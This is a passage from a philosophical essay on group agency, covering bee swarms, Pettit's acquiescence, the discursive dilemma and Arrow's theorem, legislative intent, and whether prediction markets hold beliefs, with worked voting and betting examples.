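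Few scouts visit more than one site, so hardly any bee can prefer the large box to the small ones. The comparison takes place between the dances. The scouts do not have to reach agreement. In a later experiment, Seeley and Kirk Visscher set out five good boxes close together instead of one, which spread the visiting scouts among them. The swarms took longer to prepare for flight, although the dances all pointed to the same small area. This suggests that the signal to leave depends on how many scouts meet at a single site, and Seeley puts the threshold at roughly 20 to 30. In 2012 Seeley and several colleagues showed that scouts from one site butt the dancers for a rival site and beep briefly, which tends to stop the dancing. This conflict between members helps the swarm settle on one site.

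A swarm's choice of nest shows the kind of adjustment that distinguishes a goal from a side effect. If the sites around it were different, its scouts and dances would go in different directions, but the swarm would still tend to end up in a roomy hollow. The crush under the shelter when people run out of the rain, by contrast, was a mere summed effect. It depended on the shelter's size, and under a larger roof nobody would have moved closer together to restore it. Yet there is no sign that any bee intends that "we" should move into the large box, or is aware of what other bees intend. So the restricted premise looks false as well.

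### Are human groups different?

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, accepts that ant colonies and bee swarms act for goals much as a single animal does, but doubts that human beings could form an agent in the same way. Bees do their parts more or less mechanically, without discretion. People think of whatever they do for a group as their own action, which others can blame them for or ask them to justify. Pettit infers that people can form a group agent only by *acquiescing* in it, that is, by playing the part the group's organisation requires of them and accepting that others will play theirs.

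Acquiescence has to be intentional, but only in a weak sense. A climber who knowingly and regretfully risks their health on a dangerous mountain does so intentionally in this sense, though that is not their aim. Similarly, an employee who only wants the wages can knowingly help a company pursue its aims. Acquiescence doesn't have to be voluntary either. Someone who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still counts as a member of the company for Pettit's purposes.

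Pettit's condition requires much less than a shared intention. The reluctant employee need not intend that "we" increase the company's profits, and may even hope that profits fall. Under this condition, a *human* group has goals of its own only if its members knowingly take part. That is weaker than the premise that a collective has goals only if its members share an intention, although the condition seems at first to support that premise. Members may have conflicting or unrelated aims, as long as they know they are taking part.

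Pettit's reasons don't fully support even the weaker premise. People can act deliberately without knowing what their action contributes to. For years, millions of people transcribed scanned books by typing out distorted words to prove to a website that they were human. They chose to type the words and could have been asked to justify it, but many didn't know they were helping to digitise books. Pettit could reply that we would hardly call them members of the group agent that did the digitising, and that seems right. But this shows only that membership requires some awareness, not that a system whose components are unaware of it can't have a goal. Pettit's own view of bees implies that some such systems do have goals.

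List and Pettit's earlier book, also called *Group Agency* (2011), was more permissive. According to Shussett, they argue that a group agent can come about without a joint intention in some circumstances, and that members of a large one, such as a terrorist organisation, may not even know of each other's existence. The terrorist example shows that a group agent can exist without a joint intention, but not that it can exist when its human members are completely unaware of it. Members who have never heard of one another lack the common awareness that a joint intention requires, but each of them presumably knows that the organisation exists and that they are working for it, so they would pass Pettit's later test.

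Stoutland describes a company whose managers disagree about next year's sales target and settle on a figure that none of them favoured. The company then has an aim that no member shares. This doesn't refute the argument's first premise either, because the managers may well share an intention to run the company together. But it does show that a group can have a goal that isn't among the goals of its members, even when the group is well organised and everyone in it knows what is going on.

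### Speaking for a group

For Pettit, members acquiesce in a *voice* that lays down the group's goals and its beliefs about the world, and so what each member should do when acting for it. Pettit takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described companies of merchants that let one person speak for them. If the members have agreed to follow whatever this spokesperson lays down, the spokesperson's statement that the company aims to open a branch in Venice gives the company that aim, rather than reporting one it already had.

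Pettit admits that a group with a single all-powerful spokesperson may be no more than one individual with helpers. The more interesting groups construct a voice by following a procedure. Simple majority voting will not always work, because majorities can endorse judgements that contradict one another. Pettit therefore suggests that members take a provisional vote on each question, check the result against their earlier decisions, and discuss which decision to give up if they conflict. Their final position may include a claim that most of them voted against.

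A group with a voice can also make commitments. When a person fails to act on an intention they have reported, they can say that they misread their own mind or have since changed it. A company that has announced it will refund its customers can't use the first excuse, because the announcement gave it the intention. It can also give up the second excuse by promising not to change its mind, if a reputation for reliability is valuable enough to make it keep that promise. Pettit thinks a group could in principle be an agent without this ability, but any group with the other features will have it and would struggle to do business without it.

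Pettit made a related claim in 2014, that our ordinary warrant for treating groups as agents comes from engaging with them as we do with other people. For example, a customer makes a contract with a company, complains when it breaks the terms and expects an answer. On this view, people do not usually get the idea of a group agent by watching an organisation from outside and finding that they can predict its behaviour from a hypothesis about its goals.

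That seems a fair description of how people treat companies, and it helps to explain why it sounds odd to say that a market wants something. Nobody can negotiate with the price of a Democratic bet, and no trader has the authority to make promises on its behalf. But something we can't engage with may still have goals. Nobody can negotiate with a swarm of bees, for example, yet experiments justify attributing a goal to it. A chatbot, by contrast, will answer complaints and produce promises, but the people who wrote its training text never authorised it to speak for them, so its fluent conversation is no evidence that it is a group agent with those writers as members.

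### Carrying one table

A group can have a goal without a shared intention, and a shared intention doesn't make a group a lasting agent. Ana and Ben meet all of Bratman's conditions while they are on the stairs with the table, but once it is in the bedroom, they have no remaining goal as a pair.

Pettit's example is a group of strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water. None of them can reach the child alone, so they form a chain and pull the child out. This is a joint action, and each of them intends that they save the child. Suppose instead that the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. Pettit argues that nothing about the group settles what it would have done. An observer could only guess what plan, if any, those individuals would have come up with. A company or a club, by contrast, has a procedure for making plans, so there is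 often an answer to how it would respond to a new situation, even if some of its staff had left.

Stoutland uses the word "agent" more broadly than Pettit. Two people who hold up a long board to nail it in place are a *plural agent*, because lifting the board is one act that belongs to both and can't be divided between them. But Stoutland agrees that this "we" does not exist beyond the act. *Collective agents*, such as a senate or a university, outlive particular members and usually have offices whose holders can speak for the whole. Stoutland and Pettit disagree more about what to call the people on the beach than about what those people can do.

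The difference is partly one of degree. Ana and Ben will try the lift if the stairs are blocked, so for ten minutes they pursue a goal under changing conditions. But they have no way to replace Ben if he walks off, or to decide what to carry next. Four musicians who play together for an evening are in the same position, but Stoutland notes that they might later establish themselves as the Toledo Quartet, which could outlast all its founders.

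Much of what people achieve together may not need a group agent. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Spiegel interprets Tomasello's experiments on cooperation as cases of individuals synchronising their intentions. On this view, the beach rescue would be a typical human achievement and the company would be a special case.

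### Reasoning as a group before there is one

Pettit says that people go from playing together for an evening to being the Toledo Quartet when they start to reason as a group, by checking their collective judgements and revising the ones that clash. Townsend finds this puzzling because it seems that only a group agent could reason as a group, but reasoning as a group is supposed to turn the members into a group agent.

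A shared purpose gives each member a reason to want the group's judgements to be consistent. If the majority answers in the television survey contradict one another, the station has a problem, but the viewers have no reason to care. Townsend points out that they would have a reason if they pooled their money and bought the station, because they would then have a schedule to fill and could not act on contradictory instructions. List and Pettit can describe this shared purpose as a joint intention, which is made up of individual attitudes, so they do not have to assume that a group agent already exists. Shared intention may seem so important because it is the usual reason people set up a group agent, even if a group agent can exist without it.

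Townsend thinks the next step is harder to explain. Pettit and David Schweikard proposed that members act jointly to set goals, adopt procedures for forming judgements and choose who will act. Townsend objects that members can't intend to make the *group* rational, because each would then stop acting as an individual and start acting as part of the group. He compares this to wanting to discover by pure accident that one's partner is having an affair. A person can hope for that but can't set out to do it, because a discovery they tried to make wouldn't be an accident.

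The comparison doesn't seem quite right. Taking part in a procedure does not prevent the procedure from working. A treasurer who voted against a new roof but pays the builder because the committee approved it is still performing an ordinary intentional action, and so are members who take a provisional vote, notice a contradiction and vote again. If these steps keep the committee's judgements consistent over time, it is reasonable to say that the committee is reasoning. The members can take the first step without the committee already having a mind of its own. They also don't need an earlier procedure for choosing this one, because three people can go along with the first suggestion anyone makes.

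Townsend's tentative solution is that a group becomes an agent partly because other people recognise it as one. He notes that individuals can develop similarly, as when a child becomes trustworthy by being trusted. Recognition probably does matter for a company, which can't sign a lease if nobody accepts its signature. Customers who hold a new firm to its promises also give its managers a reason to keep its decisions consistent. But a group can't need recognition to have goals, since swarms were choosing nests long before anyone was there to recognise them as agents.

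## Votes that add up to a point of view no voter holds

A group that settles every question by majority vote can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q), so finding the defendant liable means accepting P-and-Q.

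| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P-and-Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Brown, for example, thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so votes against liability. But the court accepts P, accepts Q and rejects P-and-Q, each time by two votes to one. Adams and Brown accept P, Adams and Clark accept Q, and only Adams accepts both.

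The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the *discursive dilemma* and argue that it can affect any group that has to judge connected questions. In one of their examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts only one of these points, and no two doubt the same one. Every point therefore passes two to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase.

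### Preference cycles

Majorities can also have inconsistent preferences, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose the town committee has a grant to spend on a library, a park or a road, and its members rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | Library | Park | Road |
| Eli | Park | Road | Library |
| Fay | Road | Library | Park |

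Dee and Fay prefer the library to the park. Dee and Eli prefer the park to the road, and Eli and Fay prefer the road to the library. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them, because the library's utility would have to be higher than itself.

The judges' problem reappears when the members are asked whether the library is better than the park, whether the park is better than the road, and whether the library is better than the road. Dee answers yes to all three, as Adams did. Fay answers yes, no, no, like Brown, and Eli answers no, yes, no, like Clark. A majority accepts each of the first two claims, but a majority rejects the third, which follows from them.

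If the committee votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, whichever option the chair holds back until the last vote wins. If the chair holds back the road, the library beats the park and then loses to the road. A reporter who writes that the committee wanted a road may only be describing the order of the votes.

### Two impossibility theorems

A better voting rule might seem to be the obvious solution. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose a finite group of two or more voters has at least three options. Arrow's conditions are that the rule should:

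- accept any combination of complete and transitive rankings from the voters
- always produce a complete and transitive ranking for the group
- rank A above B if every voter does
- compare A with B using only the voters' rankings of those two options
- not have a dictator, meaning a voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

Majority voting on pairs of options fails because its results are not always transitive. A points system that gives 2 points to a voter's best option, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst produces a transitive ranking, but it breaks the condition that the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. If Dee moves the road from last place to second, above the park, the library's lead over the park grows by a point, although Dee preferred the library to the park all along.

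List and Pettit's theorem is about judgements, not preferences. They assume that each member's judgements are *complete* (for every proposition under discussion, the member accepts either it or its negation), *consistent* (the member never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (the member accepts any of the propositions that follow from others the member accepts). They want the group's judgements to have the same three properties, and they place three conditions on the rule that produces them:

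- *Universal domain:* the rule works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- *Anonymity:* it doesn't matter which member holds which judgements.
- *Systematicity:* the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit prove that no rule satisfies all these conditions if a group of two or more members has to judge P, Q, P-and-Q and the negation of P-and-Q.

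The example of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same answer. P, Q and not-(P-and-Q) each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply P-and-Q. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept P-and-Q, since it has not accepted the negation. But P-and-Q implies P, which the court has not accepted.

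The argument does not depend on majority rule, so requiring two-thirds of the votes, or even a single vote, would not help. List and Pettit extend the proof to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, P-and-Q and its negation can each have half the votes, so the group must accept both or neither.

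### Escaping the theorem

Systematicity is the most doubtful condition, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. It requires the court to treat liability the same way as the question whether there was a contract, although the law makes liability depend on the answers to the other two questions.

A *premise-based* procedure drops that requirement. The judges vote only on P and Q and derive the rest by logic, so they find the defendant liable. Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, they vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable. The court then either has no agreed position on P and Q or must reject the majority view on at least one of them.

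The premise-based procedure does not always favour the same side. In another case from Kornhauser and Sager, a court must order a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence *or* the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore want a retrial, but each ground fails by two to one, so a court that votes on the premises refuses it. Members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. For example, someone who is sure that there was a contract and that the defendant is not liable can infer that there was no breach.

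Groups can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the other conditions. A company can drop anonymity by giving its directors the last word. A group can also accept a proposition only if it has very strong support. List showed that a group deciding *k* propositions, not counting negations separately, will never contradict itself if it requires a majority larger than (*k* − 1)/*k*. For the judges, this means more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then dissent from any accepted proposition, so even if three are accepted, at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the group's judgments are too. However, a group with this rule often reaches no decision. In the contract case, the judges would not accept any of the propositions or their negations.

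The dilemma also disappears if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgements match that person's and are consistent. Adams, Brown and Clark can't form such a row, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the row's two ends.

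Preferences in real groups may often be orderly enough to avoid these problems. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, cites the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who argue from voting records that preferences in the United States Congress fit a single scale from conservative to liberal reasonably well. Tan also quotes the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who thinks predictions of endless cycling fail in experiments and are unrealistic. So the theorems establish limits on what any rule can guarantee, but they don't show that most groups run into trouble most of the time.

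### A view that the majority rejects

A group that never returned to an old question might rarely meet the dilemma, but a group with a lasting purpose builds up a record. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to increase other spending. If we assume that it won't borrow, the members might hold these views:

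| | Raise taxes? | Increase defence spending? | Increase other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Although each member favours a budget the party could afford, the majority's positions can't all be funded together, so any affordable programme must go against the majority on at least one point. The party could reopen the question of taxes or defence, but Pettit argues that a party that always dropped its old commitments to suit the latest vote would become a laughing stock. Sometimes it must let its past decisions settle the new question, and so reject the extra spending that most of its members favour. The workers' case is more extreme, because if they vote on each premise, their company adopts the view that it should buy the device, even though every worker rejects that view.

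List and Pettit conclude that we can't work out such a group's attitudes by looking at its members' attitudes one proposition at a time. They describe the relationship in terms of *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too. For example, a picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because it can't change unless at least one pixel does.

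Suppose Clark changes sides on both premises and now agrees with Brown that there was a contract but no breach. Clark still votes against liability, so the votes on liability are the same as before, with Adams for and Brown and Clark against. But Q, the premise that there was a breach, now fails by two votes to one, so a court using the premise-based procedure no longer finds the defendant liable. The court's view on liability therefore does not supervene on the judges' views on liability. It does supervene on their views on all the questions, taken together with the procedure they follow, so the group's view involves nothing beyond the judges and what they do.

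This is a clear counterexample to Quinton's claim that attributing an attitude to a group just means attributing it to most or all of its members. It does not by itself prove that the group is an agent, since a spreadsheet could add up the votes on P and Q and print the right conclusion. Pettit's case also depends on what the group does next. An organised group acts on its judgements, gives them up when evidence goes against them, and stays fairly constant over time. For a functionalist, having beliefs and goals consists of behaving in this way.

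Pettit considers several objections to calling such a group an agent. One is that somebody might have fixed its responses in advance, as the programmers did with Block's table of conversations, but the group forms its judgements through its members' discussions and votes. Another is that it may lack a history of natural selection to determine what its attitudes are about, but its members state its judgements in words that already have meanings. A third is that counting both the company and the workers counts the same thing twice. Pettit replies that a company can't exist without its members but can hold a view that none of them holds.

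### Do the members' own goals explain everything?

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the mathematics but argues that only the members are real agents. On this *fictionalist* view, talk of group agents can still be useful. Moen relies on Dennett's principle of parsimony, by which we should not attribute more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and desires explain what the group does, we don't need to attribute a mind to the group.

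Pettit argued in a 2014 article that group agents are not fictions of any of three kinds. First, the group's attitudes could be a figure of speech for those of its members, as Quinton thought. Second, they could be a figure of speech for those of a spokesperson or ruling majority, as in Hobbes. Pettit thinks the discursive dilemma undermines both suggestions, because a group that keeps its views consistent can't just repeat what most of its members think. Third, group agents could be a convenient assumption in a theory, as when scholars of international relations model countries as rational actors. Pettit appeals to Dennett's interpretationism to argue that a group's agency is not fictional if treating the group as an agent reliably makes sense of what it does.

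Moen replies that this overlooks how much control the members have. If Brown sets the court's agenda and wants the defendant to win, Brown can put only liability to the vote. Members can also vote insincerely. If the court votes on the premises but Brown cares most about the verdict, Brown can defeat P and save the defendant by claiming to think that there was no contract. Clark could do the same by claiming that there was no breach. Moen infers that if both vote sincerely and the court finds the defendant liable, they cared more about the premises than about the verdict. Such opportunities are common. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, every non-dictatorial voting procedure is open to manipulation, and Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgements.

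A group can even reject something that all its members believe. To make Moen's abstract example concrete, suppose a council will close a bridge only if it accepts both that the bridge has a crack and that a crack is reason enough to close it. All three councillors know about the crack, but two of them want to keep the bridge open. Neither knows how the others will vote, so each votes against both premises to be safe. The council's official view is then that the bridge has no crack. This is baffling if we treat the council as a truth-seeking agent, but the two councillors' motives explain it easily.

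This is a serious objection to treating the members as the group's eyes and ears, as List and Pettit do, but it's less clear that it rules out a group agent. People sometimes refuse to believe obvious things for similar reasons, as when someone who can't afford a new car decides that the noise from the engine is nothing to worry about. We can explain that refusal by the person's wishes and still say that the person has beliefs.

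Moen also claims that the members' preferences, rather than the procedure, determine the result. This is true in Moen's examples, where Brown and Clark care about the same kind of thing, but if they care about different things, the same beliefs and preferences can lead to opposite results under different procedures. Suppose Brown mainly wants the court to declare that there was a contract, while Clark mainly wants the defendant to win. If the court votes on premises, Clark will vote insincerely against Q, and the defendant will win. If the verdict comes from the vote on liability, Brown will vote insincerely that the defendant is liable, because that verdict implies that there was a contract, and the defendant will lose.

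Moen could accept this, because a procedure can be part of the environment in which individuals pursue their aims. But the individual-level explanation then requires knowing what each member believes, cares about most and expects the others to do. Such an explanation is also easy to make up afterwards. If we infer one preference from an insincere vote and another from a sincere vote, no vote could count against the theory unless we had independent evidence of what the members wanted. Brown may simply have thought it wrong for a judge to lie. Describing the group as an agent requires knowing only its past judgements and its habit of staying consistent with them.

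Fictionalism therefore seems more convincing for some groups than for others. If a chair arranges a small committee's agenda to get the same result every time, the goal is the chair's. The aims of particular judges explain much less when a court follows its precedents for decades while all its judges retire and are replaced by others with different priorities. Moen resists comparing members with brain cells because neurons do not scheme. This objection shows that groups can go wrong in a way that brains can't, but not that they always do.

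### Is it reasoning?

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) accepts that group agents exist but doubts that List and Pettit have described how to make one. People often vote the same way for different reasons, and those reasons will lead them to vote differently on the next question. Constraints on the voting may remove the resulting contradictions, but Rovane doesn't count that as reasoning.

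Rovane's example is the Columbia University philosophy department, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Some members wanted two foreign languages, others wanted a serious course in logic, and Rovane wanted no general requirement except a dissertation. Voting on each item separately could have produced an incoherent list. The department could have avoided this by voting on complete, coherent packages, but members might still have voted for the winning package for different reasons. If a student had asked why the department had these requirements, the director of graduate studies could only have answered that a majority had voted for them.

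According to Rovane, a group that really reasons pools all its members' considerations and works out what they jointly support. For example, if the department decided that a language requirement was pointless unless the standard was high, it would have to ask whether the same applied to logic. Rovane's other model is the Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb. General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but their director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on joint meetings and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend. They needed to find out what their combined results meant, and a vote would have been an absurd way to settle that.

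Rovane is right that consistency is not enough, since a group could be consistent and have no idea why it holds its views. But voting on premises does supply some reasons. A court that finds a defendant liable this way can explain that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. It may have no shared reason for thinking there was a contract, but individuals also hold some beliefs for which they can give no further reason. Pooled discussion also has to end. If the philosophers consider every argument and still disagree about how much languages matter, they will have to vote, or some of them will have to give way.

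Some of this disagreement is about what counts as voting. Rovane allows that members might vote on packages with written reasons attached, but says that if those reasons also governed later decisions, the method would be deliberation rather than mere aggregation. Pettit recommends something similar when he asks members to check a provisional vote against their earlier commitments. The difference matters more for large groups. Rovane does not offer her account as a realistic model of most political decision-making, and thinks that the less a group resembles it, the less clear it is that the group is an agent. By that standard, a research team may qualify as an agent more easily than a parliament.

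### What the legislature meant

Courts regularly have to ask what a legislature intended by an unclear law. Hundreds of people may have voted for the text, and many may not have read it, since specialist drafters write most bills. Yet lawyers read the law as if someone had written it for a purpose.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. His argument draws on Arrow's theorem. If majority preferences can cycle, the law that passes may depend as much on the order of votes as on what anyone wanted. Legislators also vote for the same bill for different reasons, such as believing in it or pleasing constituents. Compromise and strategic voting make their real aims hard to discover.

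Many lawyers share these doubts. *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (Lincoln's Inn, 2020) notes that the High Court of Australia has called legislative intention a fiction with no useful purpose. Manning (2015) finds the same scepticism on several sides of American legal theory. Textualists think it hopeless to look for what Congress intended, so they ask how a reasonable person would read the words of a statute. Most of their rivals also doubt that anyone can find out what Congress actually decided in hard cases.

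Arrow's theorem applies to more than legislatures, however. Arrow, whom Tan quotes, thought that failing to meet the conditions was a fair criticism of a procedure, but that it applied to every procedure and so could not distinguish one from another. Someone who concludes from the theorem that Congress never intends anything should be equally doubtful that voters chose a president or that a divided court reached a decision.

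The legal scholar Richard Ekins gives a different answer to Shepsle. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, he thinks the sceptics defeat only a caricature, in which the legislature's intention is the sum of its members' intentions. In his alternative, as Collins and Tan explain in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, legislators share a standing intention to make law for the common good through a structured procedure, and each bill puts an "open proposal" before them. The proposal's content is the meaning that a reasonable sole legislator, attentive to the context, would likely intend. Members can know what they are voting on without sharing motives, and even those who vote against the bill can agree that it has become law.

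This explains how a legislature could intend something that most of its members never thought about. But Collins and Tan object that real legislators may not all have the standing intention, and that it is unclear how the imaginary sole legislator relates to the actual legislature. The second objection matters because readers can ask what a single sensible author would have meant by almost any text, including one that a committee assembled by accident. The answer would help them interpret the text, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had that purpose.

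Tan (2024) defends the simpler idea that a legislature intends what a large enough proportion of its members intend, and allows that some members may rely on their party's experts. It is difficult to explain why such an intention belongs to the legislature. Tan mentions the objection that most lecturers in a law school may prefer black to other colours, but it would be strange to say that the law school prefers black. Tan replies in part that even large, uncoordinated groups, such as a crowd of protesters, can express an intention, and that only some of the intentions a majority shares matter to the institution.

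Collins and Tan propose instead that the legislature has what Rovane calls a *rational point of view*, a set of connected commitments that persists as members come and go. What it intends by a statute depends on how the statute fits with its other commitments, even if the legislators who passed it had something else in mind. Similarly, the past decisions of Pettit's party can commit it to something most of its members reject. But if judges alone reconcile one statute with another, the resulting purpose may belong to the courts as much as to the legislature.

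Tan's article gives an Australian example of a legislature making its intention clearer. A section of the Migration Act described part of the Act as an exhaustive statement of what a fair hearing required on the matters it dealt with. In *Saeed*, the court compared this section with section 57 and decided that the first section did not fully exclude the further duties of fairness that judges had developed. Parliament then amended section 57, and the minister told members that the change would make the Act's own requirements apply to all visa applications. The wording of the original section stayed the same, but what Parliament meant by it was much clearer after the amendment.

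Parliament acted to restore a result that the court's decision had blocked, and this kind of adjustment supports attributing a goal to Parliament. The goal may still have belonged mainly to the minister's government, which noticed the problem and proposed the solution. The evidence that it was Parliament's would be stronger if a later government from the opposing party had defended the same rule against a similar ruling.

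## Whether a market believes or wants anything

Parliament restored its rule because a minister noticed that a court had read the Act differently. Nobody in a market is responsible for keeping the price in line with anything, yet commentators say that the market believes a candidate will win or wants lower interest rates. The case that markets believe things is much better than the case that they want things, so the two claims need separate treatment.

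### How prices gather knowledge

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a society's main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half-empty, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that will be gone next week. A central planner can't collect such facts as statistics because they change too quickly and depend too much on local detail.

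In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about the change redirect resources, the price rises, and other users economise. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes for those substitutes. Most of the people who adjust never learn why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. In Hayek's words, "the whole acts as one market", and it reaches a solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached.

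This does not show that the market believes tin is scarce. Hayek compares prices to a telecommunications system and to the dials an engineer watches, and a dial can carry information without believing anything. His argument also doesn't establish how much of the scattered knowledge gets into the price. That question can be answered more exactly for betting markets, because each trader's belief is a single probability.

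### The price as an average of beliefs

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) calculate the price when traders follow the *Kelly rule*, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. This is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of a trader's wealth adds the same utility.

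Suppose a bet pays one dollar if an event happens, and its price is m. A trader who gives the event a probability p above m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it. A trader whose p is below m stakes (m − p)/m against it. The bets on the two sides match when

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where w₁ is the first trader's share of the total wealth, p₁ is that trader's belief, and so on. The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

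For example, suppose Ivo has $60 and thinks the event has a 70% chance, while Jo has $40 and thinks it has a 20% chance. The price is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. At that price Ivo stakes 40% of his money on the event and Jo stakes 60% of hers against it. Both stakes come to $24, so the market clears at 50%, a probability neither believes.

| | Before the bet | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
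|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo's wealth (belief 0.7) | $60 | $84 | $36 |
| Jo's wealth (belief 0.2) | $40 | $16 | $64 |
| Price of the next such bet | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A statistician who knows nothing about Ivo and Jo might consider two hypotheses, that events of this kind happen 70% of the time or 20% of the time. She gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%. When the event happens, by Bayes' rule she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave the event, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The first hypothesis rises to 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.50 = 84%, and the second falls to 16%. These are exactly the traders' new shares of the wealth. The next price rises to 0.62, although neither trader has changed their mind.

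Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with equal wealth and fixed beliefs about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The traders bet on the same kind of event 150 times, and the price closely followed the frequency with which the event had happened so far. No trader learned anything, but money moved to those with more accurate beliefs, which gave those beliefs more weight in the price. Similarly, a honeybee swarm compares nest sites through its scouts' dances, though hardly any scout compares two sites itself.

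There is also a limit on how much worse the market's forecasts can be than any one trader's, however the events turn out. Suppose we penalise each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over any number of bets, the market's total penalty exceeds a given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. Jo's initial share is 0.4, so the market's total penalty can exceed hers by at most ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92, even after a thousand bets.

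### Is this a belief?

On several accounts of the mind, there is a strong case that the market has a collective belief. An interpretationist can predict the price by treating the market as one statistician who follows Bayes' rule. A functionalist can point to the distribution of wealth among traders, which reflects the evidence so far and determines the next forecast.

Prices also avoid the kind of inconsistency in the three judges' votes. If a bet on "contract and breach" cost more than a bet on "contract", anyone could sell the first, buy the second and make money whatever the truth was. Pennock and Wellman (1997) note in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* that prices which conflict with the logical relations between events can't be an equilibrium, because traders would want to place unlimited bets against them.

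It is less clear that the price is the market's *opinion*, because it depends on more than the traders' opinions. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, shows that traders with other attitudes to risk combine their beliefs by other formulas. For one common kind of caution, the size of a trader's bets doesn't depend on their wealth, and the price is a rescaled geometric mean of the beliefs. If Ivo and Jo are equally cautious in this way, the price is

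√(0.7 × 0.2) / [√(0.7 × 0.2) + √(0.3 × 0.8)] ≈ 0.43.

If they instead care only about their expected winnings, and can't bet more than they have, each stakes everything and the price is 0.60. So the same two people, with their beliefs and money unchanged, can produce a price of 0.43, 0.50 or 0.60. Because the price depends partly on the traders' appetite for risk, it can't be read simply as a probability.

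The comparison with Bayes' rule also requires a series of bets that pay out, but bets on a presidential election pay out only once, at the end. The price of the Democratic bet fell after the first debate in 2012, most plausibly because traders changed their minds. If so, the traders did the learning and the market combined the results.

Real traders often pay attention to the price as well. Many stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, which is equivalent to moving their own belief part of the way towards the market's. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated traders who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the event's frequency had settled near one half. It matched the estimates of a forecaster who gives recent events extra weight and gradually forgets older ones. The market still behaved like a single believer, but a worse one than when traders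 staked the full Kelly amount.

A more basic difficulty is that both List's and Stalnaker's accounts require beliefs to guide action towards a goal. A thermometer registers the temperature but does not act on it. Unless the market also wants something, its price may be more like a thermometer reading than a belief.

### Adding up what people buy

A market's desires would most obviously show in what its participants buy. Economists often treat a population of consumers as a *representative agent*, an imagined chooser whose choices match the population's summed choices. If such a chooser always existed, its utility function would be a natural candidate for what the market wants.

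However, the summed choices of consistent people can be inconsistent. Suppose Gita and Hugo each have $12 to spend on apples and bread. Gita buys six apples before she buys any bread, and Hugo buys six loaves before he buys any apples. They shop on two days:

| | Monday: apples $2, bread $1 | Tuesday: apples $1, bread $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 6 apples | 6 apples, 3 loaves |
| Hugo | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 6 loaves |
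| Total | 9 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |

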